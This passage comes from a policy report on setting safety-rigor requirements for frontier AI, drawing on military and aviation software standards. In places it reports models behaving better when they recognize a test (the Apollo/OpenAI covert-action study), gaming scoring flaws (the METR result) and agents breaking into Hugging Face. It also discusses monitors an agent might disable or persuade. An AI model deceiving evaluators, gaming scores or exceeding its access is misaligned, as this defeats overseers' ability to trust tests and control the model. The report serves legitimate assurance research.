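A reviewer also needs something to check the network against. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, explain that engineers normally verify a program against a specification, which defines the right outputs or how to compute them. In machine learning, the specification is only implicit in the developers' choice of data set and training objective. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats the training examples as the specification and notes that it will always be incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input.

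Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. A reviewer can judge whether a rule against helping people make weapons is a good one, but she can't identify the weights that implement it or show that no other weights work against it. Aviation has the same difficulty, because its software standards expect developers to trace source code to functional requirements. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by two aviation standards bodies, describes the detailed design that a machine develops as "not directly traceable to functional needs".

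### The military tasks applied to a language model

Suppose a chemical plant connects a large language model to its control system. The model reads alarms, maintenance logs and messages from operators, and opens and closes valves on its own. A wrong command could release toxic gas and kill somebody, and nothing else would stop the release in time. The severity is Catastrophic and the software is autonomous, so the index is SwCI 1.

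The plant's engineers can write and review some requirements in the normal way, such as a rule that the model must never open the drain valve while the tank is under pressure. But they can't list the right response to every message an operator might type. If they could, they wouldn't need a language model. In a US Navy study, *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) say that developers who know all the inputs and outputs should write traditional code instead of using machine learning.

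The work is also hard to divide between the plant and the model's developer. The plant's engineers understand its valves but don't know the training data, and the developer may not know that anyone has connected the model to a valve. MIL-STD-882E's rule also covers purchased software, so the plant could not skip the analysis by saying it was the developer's responsibility.

Architecture analysis transfers much better. Engineers can examine what the model can read, which commands it can give, who can send it messages, and what happens if an answer arrives late. They can also put a small conventional program between the model and the valves to block any command outside safe limits. Kroll and Berzins discuss bounding what a system may do, so that engineers can claim that any behavior within the bounds is safe. The claim depends on assumptions that are hard to check, such as that the pressure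 sensor works and that somebody has thought of every dangerous combination of valves. Still, the blocking program can be short enough for engineers to analyze down to the code.

This works because opening a valve is a simple action with a known effect. A model that advises chemists produces text, and no simple measurement like pressure separates helpful text from dangerous text. Its developer can add a filter, but a filter that understands chemistry is probably another neural network, so the same questions about analysis and testing apply to it.

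Design analysis of the model itself is hard because nobody assigned jobs to its parts. Engineers know how many layers a network has and how they connect, but they don't know in advance which weights will matter for valves and which for recipes, and many weights matter for both. So they can't separate critical functions from the rest, although the military guide requires it. Without that separation, further training to improve how the model handles valves calls for retesting everything else it does. Further training to improve its French could also change how it handles valves, which is a reason to repeat the safety tests.

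The plant could start its code analysis with the ordinary programs that train and run the model, because a bug in the training program could attach the wrong answers to thousands of examples. But even a training program with no bugs can produce a model that behaves dangerously. The military guide also calls for engineers to verify that every variable in a critical module has a predefined behavior, and no individual weight has one. Nagy and Sivapragasam concluded that completing the full set of tasks would likely be impossible for a machine-learning function whose failure could be catastrophic.

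Mathematical proof can establish some properties of a neural network without anyone reading its weights. According to the National Academies, such methods can certify that a vision system will resist certain small changes to an image, but they cover only a very restricted set of changes and do not scale to large networks. It is also unclear how to specify the property to prove. Nobody has a formal definition of an image that contains a car, let alone of a message that an operator means as an emergency.

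That leaves in-depth safety testing, which the plant can certainly do. It can't test everything, though. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the number of possible ten-word messages is

50,000^10 ≈ 10^47.

Conventional programs also have too many inputs to test every one, but an engineer who can read a program can see which inputs it treats alike and test a few from each group. With a neural network, testers have to assume that it responds similarly to similar inputs. The National Academies point out that safety depends on such an assumption, and that some machine-learning methods have difficulty satisfying it. Small stickers can fool a vision system in the real world, and on a well-established test of resistance to altered images, researchers had not raised accuracy much above 70 percent.

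### What interpretability can supply

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network has learned by examining its internal activity and what its outputs depend on. This can reveal mistakes that an accuracy score hides. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. If 95 of 100 bears in the test photos are standing in snow, the system can identify those 95 correctly just by detecting snow. A tool that shows which part of the image mattered would expose the problem, and engineers could confirm it by swapping the backgrounds.

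Language models are harder to examine. In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how one of its Claude models added 36 and 59, and found that one path estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. But when they asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the standard method of carrying the one. A model's own account of its reasoning is therefore a poor substitute for code analysis. The researchers also reported that their method captured only a fraction of the computation, even for short, simple prompts, and that understanding the result for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours. Methods have probably improved since, but a plant's model might process thousands of much longer prompts a day.

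Code analysis supports claims about every path through a program, but interpretability so far mostly supports claims about particular mechanisms that researchers have found. If they find a mechanism that opens the drain valve at the wrong time, they have good evidence that the model is unsafe. If they don't find one, it may not exist, or they may have looked in the wrong place. Interpretability could justify more confidence in a model that has passed other checks, but it can't yet replace the line-by-line review that SwCI 1 requires.

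### Giving the network less control

Engineers in defense and aviation have worked on this problem for several years. The Navy's early approach was to give machine learning less control. Nagy and Sivapragasam tried their ideas on a fictional system of two walking robots that deliver hazardous packages to one person. Handing a package to anyone else counted as a Catastrophic mishap. One network recognized the recipient, and its developers trained it largely on artificial images of side profiles in artificial surroundings.

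They found that the existing military method still worked for grading severity and control, because neither grade depends on whether the software uses machine learning. They had trouble carrying out the analysis and testing that the method then required. They therefore recommended that engineers first ask whether a function needs machine learning, and then justify any autonomy by explaining why a person or a conventional program could not check the result.

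Nagy and Miller applied this to the same robots in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* (2021). They listed 31 possible causes of machine-learning failures and at least 15 weapon functions, giving at least 465 combinations to assess. Since a code check was impractical, they looked for places where an operator could step in, for example by checking the recipient on a screen or canceling the delivery. They argued that enough human involvement would lower the criticality of the function and make the code check unnecessary.

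Adding an operator is good engineering if the operator can prevent the mishap, but it may change only the paperwork. Kroll and Berzins warn that people who supervise automated systems are often ineffective, because they trust the machine too much, stop paying attention or lose their skills through lack of practice. An operator who has watched 1,000 correct deliveries may approve the next one without looking closely.

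Under the military matrix, even full redundancy would only bring a network with a Catastrophic hazard to SwCI 2, as with the truck's brakes, and SwCI 2 still requires analysis of the design. Nagy and Sivapragasam treat the redundant category as the goal, but they list as an open question what it would mean to analyze the design of a network that even its developer barely understands.

Army aviation has concentrated on analyzing the surroundings of the network. Mutuel, in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a 2024 briefing from an Army safety office, recommends system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method associated with Leveson's work on accidents. Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who controls what. They then look for commands that could be unsafe and ask why someone or something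 might give them. A command can be unsafe in four ways, which are easy to apply to the plant:

- The model does not close the valve during a leak.
- It opens the drain valve while the tank is under pressure.
- It gives the right command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It keeps a valve open for too long or closes it too soon.

Engineers can do this without reading the weights, and the method can find hazards that arise even when no part fails. For example, an operator might type an ambiguous message that the model interprets reasonably but wrongly. The results become requirements and test cases, which help with the tasks that engineers can still do. The method doesn't establish how the model will respond, and Mutuel calls it "not a complete solution".

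The Army expected to assess systems ranging from simple assistance to autonomous operation that people can override, but not to certify machines whose decisions nobody can override.

### Moving the rigor to the data

Another approach is to require careful work on the training data, since the data determines much of the behavior that written code determines in other software. The Navy researchers asked developers where their data came from, whether there was enough of it, how well artificial examples represented the real world, and whether an outsider would review it. They also asked whether the model had learned to handle corrupted messages from other parts of the system. They illustrated these questions with a program that chose among five classes using 17 attributes, which is far simpler than a language model trained on much of the internet.

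Researchers at the University of York developed these ideas into a fuller method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), published in 2021. Developers start with the safety requirements of the whole system and use them to derive requirements for the machine-learning component. They then justify the data, training, verification and deployment, and assemble the evidence into a safety case. The guidance concentrates on supervised learning in which people provide the right answer for each example and training ends before the model is used.

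The National Academies propose a similar change in how engineers specify and check these components. Engineers would divide the intended conditions of use into scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing in rain, instead of collecting data at random. They would set a required accuracy for each scenario, stricter where errors do more harm, and collect enough data to reach it. A model could then not pass on its overall accuracy while doing poorly in rare situations. A separate team would collect its own test data.

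For example, suppose a braking network is right 99.9 percent of the time on dry roads and 90 percent of the time on ice. If 1 percent of driving is on ice, its overall accuracy is

0.99 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.9 ≈ 0.998, or 99.8 percent.

It would pass a single requirement of 99.5 percent but fail a separate requirement for ice set at the same level.

The scenarios still have to include the conditions that matter. The National Academies want each component to raise an alarm when it receives an unfamiliar input, but testers can only check the alarm with inputs they have thought of. Before the system goes into service, nobody can test whether these inputs resemble the unfamiliar ones it will receive. The National Academies conclude that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards, partly because their statistical methods give too little weight to rare events.

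These methods could help with a general-purpose model in a fixed role. The chemical plant could list its operating conditions, collect messages from each and have another team test the model. But the developer of a public chatbot can't divide the chatbot's conditions of use into an exhaustive set of scenarios, because users keep inventing new ones.

### How aviation limits the stakes

Civil aviation is also adapting its rules, but at first it is excluding machine learning from the functions whose failure would be most dangerous. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been working since 2019 on a standard called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The draft they presented in August 2025 covers only supervised learning models that no longer change once they are in use. Developers would still have to analyze what happens if a function fails, and they could not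 use the standard for a function that needs an assurance level above C.

Level C corresponds to a "major" failure. The limit lets engineers gain experience with machine learning where mistakes are less likely to kill anyone. But the limit depends on a correct severity rating. Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, so that rating alone would not have ruled out using a neural network for the same function.

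The committee was aiming to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The first ballot at SAE International drew about 1,800 comments. A separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027. Developers of frontier models use reinforcement learning heavily, and a language model trained that way would not qualify under the first edition, even for a minor function.

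The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is working on its own rules. Its approach includes learning assurance, which is planned work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs well on new data. EASA proposed its first AI regulations in November 2025. They cover systems that assist people or work with them, and Unmanned Airspace, a trade website, reports that rules for generative AI will come later. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency had not yet published its responses to comments on the proposal, and that a second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

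EASA has meanwhile extended its draft technical guidance to reinforcement learning and to more advanced automation. These additions bring the guidance closer to frontier models, but it is guidance for aviation, where each system has a stated job. The scope of the different approaches is as follows:

| Approach | Systems it addresses | Severity | Does it reach general-purpose models? |
|---|---|---|---|
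| Navy papers, 2021 | Machine-learning functions in weapons, tried on fictional robots | Up to Catastrophic | No |
| Army aviation, 2024 | Military AI that people can override | No limit stated | Only as part of a particular system |
| AMLAS, 2021 | Components trained by supervised learning | Depends on the surrounding system | Not designed for them |
| SAE International and EUROCAE draft | Supervised models that do not change in use | Up to level C | No |
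| EASA proposal, 2025 | AI that assists or works with people in aviation | Not the basis for its AI levels | Not yet |
| National Academies, 2025 | Components of physical systems such as vehicles | Safety-critical | Only in a defined role |

### When the model recognizes the test

All these approaches rely heavily on testing because much of the analysis is unavailable. They mostly assume that a model will respond to a test as it would to any other input. That assumption is reasonable for a network that recognizes stop signs, but a language model can sometimes infer from a prompt that it is being tested.

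In September 2025, Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI put models in artificial situations that gave them a reason to withhold or distort information. They called this behavior covert action. OpenAI had trained versions of two models to avoid it, and in one of them, o3, the rate fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions, so they couldn't rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement.

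The researchers designed the situations to provoke deception, so the 13 percent is not an estimate of how often o3 deceives ordinary users. The comparison still matters for assurance because, if a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its developers can't tell from the score alone how much of a safety improvement will persist in actual use.

More tests don't solve this problem. Suppose the plant runs 30,000 simulated emergencies and the model handles every one correctly. By the rule for failure-free tests, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is 3 ÷ 30,000, or 1 in 10,000. Now assume that the model always behaves well when it recognizes a test. Only the tests it doesn't recognize then provide evidence about real emergencies, so the bound becomes

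3 ÷ (number of tests × share the model does not recognize).

| Share of tests the model recognizes | Tests that provide evidence | Upper bound on failures in use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 90 percent | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99 percent | 300 | 1 in 100 |
| All | 0 | None |

If the model recognizes every test, a billion tests provide no more evidence than ten. Even the middle rows may be too optimistic. A simulated disaster probably looks more artificial than a routine request, so the tests the model doesn't recognize may be the ones about harmless situations. The plant also doesn't know which row applies. It can search the model's written reasoning for mentions of testing, but the model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

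Testers could fix the tests for the truck that passed on dry roads and failed on ice by adding ice. But a test of a neural network can include the right conditions and still miss a failure because something in the test reveals to the model that it is a test. Developers can make tests more realistic, for example by building them from records of actual use, and they can keep monitoring the model after release. Both measures help with common failures, but they help much less with irreversible ones.

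A result can also depend on how testers count unwanted behavior. The evaluation group METR found in June 2026 that the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR treated cheating. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 60 honestly, and gets the approved answer on another 20 by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Its score is 60 percent if cheating counts as failure, 80 percent if it counts as success, and 75 percent if the testers drop those 20 tasks. Running 10,000 tasks would make all three figures more precise, but testers would still have to choose which one to use. For a safety assessment, the 20 cases of cheating may be more important than any of the scores, since a plant's operators need to know whether the model will respond to a leak alarm by fixing the leak or by silencing the alarm.

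### What the military rule would record

Under MIL-STD-882E, the plant's model would be a High risk because nobody can complete the SwCI 1 tasks, but an official could still accept that risk. The draft aviation standard, by contrast, doesn't apply to functions this dangerous.

The rule also indicates which jobs a network could do without leaving required analysis undone. If we assume that engineers can analyze the requirements and architecture of the surrounding system but not the network's design or code, the index must be SwCI 3 or lower in criticality. The most control the network could then have is:

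| Worst possible mishap | Most control without design or code analysis |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Influential: it informs an operator who does not need the information to avoid a mishap |
| Critical | Redundant: independent protection covers every hazardous condition |
| Marginal or Negligible | Autonomous |

A language model could explain the plant's maintenance records to an operator, but it could not run the valves that hold back toxic gas. This result is sensible, but it still depends on valid tests because both jobs require some safety testing.

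Defenders of machine learning can reply that the listed tasks were designed for handwritten code, and that the military should approve others in their place. Otherwise every network in a critical role would be rated High, whether its developer had done everything possible or nothing. The standard already lets a program request approval to change the tables and tasks. In 2024 the Army was revising its own rules for determining the level of rigor, and Mutuel lists AI among the subjects planned for edition F of MIL-STD-882.

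In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, several of whom work in the Pentagon's AI office, show how this could work. They propose that developers state what must be true for a system to be safe and effective, and support each claim with evidence such as records of training data, security tests and earlier safety assessments. Developers choose the methods, and officials approve the claims and evidence before the system goes into use. The approval lasts only as long as the developers keep checking the system. The proposal covers many kinds of military AI, including generative models.

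Substitutes are reasonable when they would catch the same mistakes. For the tiny braking network, four tests cover every combination of pedal and obstacle, so they can replace a review of its code. For the language model at the plant, suppose that one unusual phrase in a maintenance log causes it to open the drain valve. In a conventional program, a reviewer could find the line that responds to the phrase. Reviewing the model's training data might reveal the problem if the phrase is there, and testing might reveal it if somebody happens to try the phrase. Doing both is much better than doing neither, but they could still miss a fault that the original code analysis was meant to find. An official who approves the substitutes should therefore also have to accept that risk, instead of treating the code analysis as complete.

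## What would a rigor requirement for frontier AI look like, and what speaks against it?

A rigor requirement for frontier AI would set the minimum evidence a developer has to produce, and that minimum would rise with the harm a failure could cause. Two proposals from 2026 come close, but neither ties the amount of evidence directly to severity.

### Existing proposals

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want independent experts to check AI companies' safety and security claims using confidential information. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies:

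| Level | Length and access | What auditors can find | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks. Auditors query several versions of one system, can switch off its filters, and see a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and anything the company hides |
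| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Auditors see part of the models' inner workings, read full safety cases and interview staff | Sloppy practices and cherry-picked test results | Problems in systems they did not sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years. Auditors have full access to all models and may examine anything | Most concealment, and major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
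| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Several independent teams inspect hardware and make unannounced visits | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade inspection |

The levels differ most in how much auditors trust the company. At AAL-1, they largely accept the company's statements. At AAL-2, they gather most of the evidence themselves but assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. At AAL-4, they assume that a rich and determined company will try to cheat, which is why Brundage and colleagues suggest this level for verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China.

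They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They said AAL-2 might be ready by the middle of the year and the other two in 2027, if enough investment came soon.

The scale therefore measures the auditors' access and confidence. Auditors could conclude with high confidence in an AAL-3 audit that a company's safeguards are very poor. Severity matters only in choosing a level, since a higher level may suit risks that worry people more. Brundage and colleagues leave this choice mostly open. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, so their main recommendation depends on how advanced a company is.

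Feakins and colleagues object that developers' safety cases for frontier AI mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found no dangerous behavior. Aerospace engineers also test their products, but they base their claim of safety on decisions they made throughout the design. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to identify hazards at the start, reduce them at every stage from the training data to retirement, and record the risk that remains. A named person would then have to accept that risk or pay for more work.

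This would make the evidence more complete but would not establish how much is enough. For that, Feakins and colleagues point to safety integrity levels, the grades used in industrial control. They think similar standards could be useful for AI, though they acknowledge long-standing reservations about such levels. But engineers choose an integrity level by assessing the risk, which normally requires a likelihood as well as a severity, and the likelihood is what is missing for the worst AI hazards.

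### An illustrative matrix

The following matrix is this report's own illustration, and no regulator has adopted or proposed it. Like the military matrix, it combines the severity of a harm with what could prevent the software from causing it, but it adds higher severity levels. The severity limits come from the Pentagon's top severity category, OpenAI's definition of a systemic risk, and the epidemic that biosecurity forecasters considered.

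| Independent safeguards | Limited: no deaths, under $10 million | Severe: 1 to 50 deaths, or $10 million to $1 billion | Mass: over 50 deaths, or over $1 billion | Extreme: 100,000 deaths or more, or permanent loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 4 |
| One | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| Two or more | Level 1 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |

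A safeguard counts only if it still works when the model misbehaves, when the user wants to cause harm, and when the other safeguards fail. A model's training to refuse dangerous requests doesn't count, because it is part of the model. Three similar filters count as one, because the same trick may get past all of them.

Each level includes the work of the levels below it:

| Level | Evidence the developer must produce | Clean trials of each safeguard | Outside audit |
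|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A list of hazards and standard tests for dangerous abilities | 30 | None |
| 2 | Tests of the whole system with its real tools, and attacks on each safeguard by skilled people | 300 | AAL-1 |
| 3 | Tests with the safeguards switched off, a review of training data and rewards, and a search for signs that the model recognizes tests | 3,000 | AAL-2 |
| 4 | A safety case before training begins and before it continues, a study of the model's internal activity, and attacks on the monitoring | 30,000 | AAL-3 |

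The trial numbers set a minimum amount of testing, which current company frameworks mostly do not specify. The rule for failure-free tests gives an upper bound on a safeguard's failure rate, not on the probability of a catastrophe. If the trials resemble real use, 300 without a failure give a bound of 1 percent, and 30,000 give 0.01 percent.

As in the military rule, a developer that leaves out a task would have to record a risk, and someone outside the company would have to accept that risk. Developers would often leave out tasks at level 4, because engineers can't fully analyze a neural network and AAL-3 audits may not exist yet.

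### Three uses of a model

The matrix grades each use of a model separately. Brundage and colleagues note that a model may refuse harmful requests in a chat but still enable harm as part of an agent that carries out long chains of actions. Conversely, strong controls around a model with worrying abilities can keep the risk low.

| Use | Worst credible harm | Independent safeguards | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
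| Chatbot that clearly can't help with weapons | Severe | One: a filter | 2 |
| Chatbot that might help someone start an epidemic | Extreme | One: a filter | 4 |
| The same chatbot, only for vetted laboratories | Extreme | Two: a filter and vetting | 3 |
| Coding agent with open internet access | Mass | None | 4 |
| Coding agent that can reach only approved sites | Mass | One: a network block | 3 |
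| The same agent with a separate live monitor | Mass | Two: a network block and a monitor | 2 |
| Model that trains its successor and checks its own work | Extreme | None | 4 |
| The same model with two separate outside checks | Extreme | Two | 3 |

A chatbot without tools only produces text, so nobody gets hurt unless a person acts on it. In ordinary use, that person can notice bad advice. But someone who wants to start an epidemic won't try to prevent harm, so the required level of rigor depends mostly on what information the chatbot can provide. If tests can't rule out that it could help such a person, the developer has to do the level 4 work or restrict access. If the chatbot clearly lacks this ability, the worst credible outcome may be that a user dies after following its medical advice or being encouraged by it to self-harm.

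A coding agent with network access can cause harm even if its user has good intentions, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. The developer can reduce the required assurance work by adding a small conventional program that blocks access to all but a few approved sites. A live monitor counts as a second safeguard only if the agent can't disable it or persuade it to approve an attack. A copy of the agent's model would be a poor monitor because it might make the same mistakes.

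The grade can also change suddenly. Brundage and colleagues warn that enabling a new tool or relaxing a filter can materially change the danger even if the model stays the same. If an engineer removes the network block to speed up a project, the agent moves from level 3 to level 4, and the old evidence no longer covers it.

A model that trains its successor may never be released to customers, so an audit of the company's products would miss it. It may write training tasks, grade the successor's answers and help design the safety tests. A hidden flaw in the model could then affect both the successor and the tests meant to find the flaw. One team of people could independently review the training data, and another could write its own tests. Neither check would count as independent if the people saw only examples the model had selected.

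### The case for required rigor

The main advantage of a rigor requirement is that people can agree on what assurance work is needed without agreeing on the probability of failure. Suppose a company puts the chance that its coding agent causes a mass-casualty attack at 1 in a million per year, and its regulator puts it at 1 in 100. They could argue for years without an event that settles it. To use the matrix, they only have to agree that such an attack is credible and that there is one safeguard against it. They can test that safeguard, and the developer then knows what work is required.

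The rule also makes the developer responsible for producing the evidence. The developer has the best access to the model, the training data and the staff, and under the matrix, missing evidence counts against the developer. If a model could be restricted only after somebody showed that it was dangerous, the developer would benefit from not looking too closely.

Finally, auditors can check whether the developer did the required work. They can count trials, repeat a sample of them and look up who approved a release. At AAL-2 they would also confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. Checking a claim that the annual chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 is much harder, because a year without a catastrophe is almost equally likely whether the true chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000.

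British workplace safety regulation offers a precedent. According to its *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases*, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gives more weight to sound engineering and operational practice where the potential consequences are high.

### If everything belongs in the top cell

A general-purpose model has so many possible uses that somebody can usually describe one that leads to disaster. Every use in the table above could kill at least one person, so all of them would be rated Catastrophic on MIL-STD-882E's severity scale. If every system gets the same severity rating, a regulator can't use the ratings to decide where to send scarce auditors.

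Extending the severity scale helps. In the illustrative matrix, three of the eight uses need level 4, three need level 3 and two need level 2. Developers can also lower the required level of rigor by adding safeguards, which is a useful incentive even if severity never changes.

The reply becomes weaker as models improve. Once developers can't rule out extreme harm from any capable model, all uses move to the last column, where only levels 3 and 4 remain. A regulator could then separate them by the number of users or by how long the model works without supervision. But these factors matter mainly because they make harm more likely, so the regulator would still be using a rough probability. That may be the right choice, as long as the regulator is open about it.

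A regulator could also accept that most frontier models need the highest level of rigor. All airliners need extensive safety work, and that requirement is still considered useful even though it doesn't distinguish between them. The drawback is that the regulator would need another way to decide which developer to inspect first.

### If developers understate the severity

A developer that expects less harm has to do less assurance work. If it has one safeguard, lowering the expected harm from Extreme to Mass means it needs an AAL-2 audit instead of an AAL-3 audit. This could save several million dollars a year and, more importantly, months of waiting. Boeing's rating of the 737 MAX's flight-control software shows that an optimistic assumption can reduce later analysis even when no one intends to deceive.

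Hiring an outside assessor doesn't necessarily help. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope and could sometimes veto publication of bad results. They also cite a concern that such conditions favor quick, quantitative methods over slower studies of how people use a system.

A regulator could set default severities instead. For example, it could grade any model that might help a novice make a pandemic virus as Extreme until the developer showed otherwise. Ziosi and colleagues collect proposals that include drawing assessors from a rotating list managed by the regulator, paying them from a common fund and giving them a legal right to publish criticism. Brundage and colleagues would require independent funding from AAL-3 upward.

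Developers can also understate a probability, which is harder for outsiders to expose than an understated severity. A critic can challenge a severity grade by identifying one credible path to greater harm, but to challenge a probability estimate of 1 in 100,000, she has to show that the path is likely enough to change the estimate.

### If people mistake completed tasks for safety

A company that completes all the level 4 tasks will want to tell the public that its model is safe, but the completed tasks only show that certain people looked for certain problems. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that become bureaucratic exercises and only confirm what their writers already believed. They cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks developers should focus on collecting evidence because writing safety cases distorts their thinking.

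Feakins and colleagues reply that making a good safety case largely means collecting evidence. The difference is when the work happens. Engineers who list hazards before training can still change the training data, while those who write the list in the week before release will be under pressure to conclude that the system is safe.

A regulator could spot empty work more easily by requiring developers to report how many problems each task found and what they changed as a result. If 3,000 attacks on a filter reveal no problems, the filter may be excellent or the attackers may be weak. The developer could check by weakening the filter on purpose and seeing whether the attackers notice. Auditors should also state what their methods could not have detected, and a finding should lapse when its assumptions no longer hold, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

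Whoever decides whether to accept the remaining danger should see the unanswered questions as well as the list of finished tasks.

### If unlimited severity demands unlimited work

If a failure could kill everybody, almost any extra test seems worthwhile, and so does the next one. Feakins and colleagues recognize this problem. They write that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity in a risk assessment would appear to be infinite.

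The proposed remedy is ALARP, the British principle that risks should be reduced to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) quotes a legal test under which the owner of a workplace must keep reducing a risk until the money, time and trouble needed to avert it would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

That is a sensible place to stop, but finding it requires a probability. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* compares the cost of a further measure with the deaths and other harm it would avoid, relative to the existing risk. Imagine a $5 million test program that would halve the chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths:

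| Chance of the accident before | Chance after | Expected deaths avoided | Cost per death avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 5 | $1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.05 | $100 million |

The program looks well worth its cost in the first row, but in the second its cost might be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. A developer that doesn't know which row applies can't tell whether it is allowed to stop.

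Extinction makes the test even less useful as a limit. If a measure lowers the chance of killing 8 billion people by one in a million, it avoids 8,000 expected deaths. At $10 million per death, this would justify spending

8,000 × $10 million = $80 billion.

ALARP would therefore permit a developer to stop only if the reduction in risk were extraordinarily small, and nobody can measure reductions that small.

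British regulators limit the work in another way. HSE expects companies to follow established good practice as a baseline, and doing so may be enough to satisfy the law. But a company may have to do more if an accident could harm many people and good practice doesn't fully cover the situation. Frontier AI is in that position because its good practice is new and incomplete.

The Department of Defense tells programs to reduce risk to the lowest acceptable level "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance". For software, that means a fixed list of tasks. A similar list for AI would be finite even if the possible harm had no limit. Its end point would be partly arbitrary, but developers could plan for it and legislators could move it. If an official considered the remaining danger too great, the answer might be to give the model less access or not to build it, instead of ordering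 another 30,000 tests.

### If the work is too slow or expensive

Certification can take longer than a model stays in use. If an audit takes three months and the developer releases a new model every two months, each report will describe a model that customers have already stopped using. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* calls a multi-year, document-based process untenable for developers who deploy new models every week or even every day.

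Zhao built a prototype that automates part of the work. It stores each safety claim as a machine-readable record containing the test, the result, the conditions and a digital fingerprint of the exact model. When developers change or combine components, fixed rules determine which claims still hold, and the software blocks a release that breaks the company's safety policy. For example, if two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote together, a cautious rule gives the pair the lower score, 0.6.

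This could save a lot of time on routine checks. But it can't catch a danger that nobody has written a test for, and the rules for combining scores may be wrong. For example, taking the lower score assumes the pair is at least as good as its weaker member. Brundage and colleagues warn that safe components can form an unsafe system, so a developer would still have to test the combination.

They also suggest timing each check according to how fast its subject changes. Auditors could examine a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, review major releases as they happen, and use automated monitoring for daily changes. Under the illustrative matrix, a developer that changed only a network block would have to repeat the tests of that block but not the review of the training data.

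Money is probably a smaller problem for the largest companies. A $5 million audit would add 0.5 percent to the cost of developing a $1 billion model, but 25 percent to the cost of a smaller company's $20 million model. The requirement could therefore help the largest developers keep out competitors, unless smaller companies could reduce the work needed to comply by offering safer, more limited products.

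Delay is a more serious drawback, especially if a competitor releases a similar model without doing the same assurance work. A law that applies to both companies solves this problem within one country, but not when the competitor is abroad. A rigor requirement also delays the benefits of safe models, which is easy to overlook because nobody can identify the patients an unreleased model would have helped.

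### What is lost without a probability

Because the military software rule ignores the probability of failure, it can waste a lot of effort. Suppose a model has two hazards, each of which could kill 1,000 people. One has a 1 in 100 chance of occurring and the other a 1 in 100,000 chance, so the expected deaths are

1,000 × 0.01 = 10, and

1,000 × 0.00001 = 0.01.

The developer has $10 million for safety work, and every $5 million spent on a hazard halves its probability. A rule based on severity alone would divide the money equally, avoiding 5 expected deaths from the likely hazard and 0.005 from the unlikely one. Spending everything on the likely hazard would reduce its probability to 1 in 400 and avoid 7.5 expected deaths, about 50 percent more.

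Spending the second $5 million on the likely hazard costs $2 million per expected death avoided (2.5 in total), while spending it on the unlikely hazard costs $1 billion per expected death avoided (0.005 in total).

The result depends on the estimate of 1 in 100,000. If the true figure for that hazard is also 1 in 100, dividing the money equally avoids 10 expected deaths, and spending everything on one hazard still avoids only 7.5:

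| True chance of the second hazard | Equal effort | Everything on the first hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 5.005 deaths avoided | 7.5 deaths avoided |
| 1 in 100 | 10 deaths avoided | 7.5 deaths avoided |

If these are the only two possibilities, equal effort does better only when there is at least about a 50 percent chance that the estimate is wrong by a factor of 1,000. So even a fairly doubtful estimate can improve decisions about where to spend money. But someone might reasonably have that much doubt about an estimate for loss of control.

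The illustrative matrix has the same weakness. It would account for a difference in safeguards, but if each hazard has one safeguard, both require level 3, however much their probabilities differ.

### A rule that uses both

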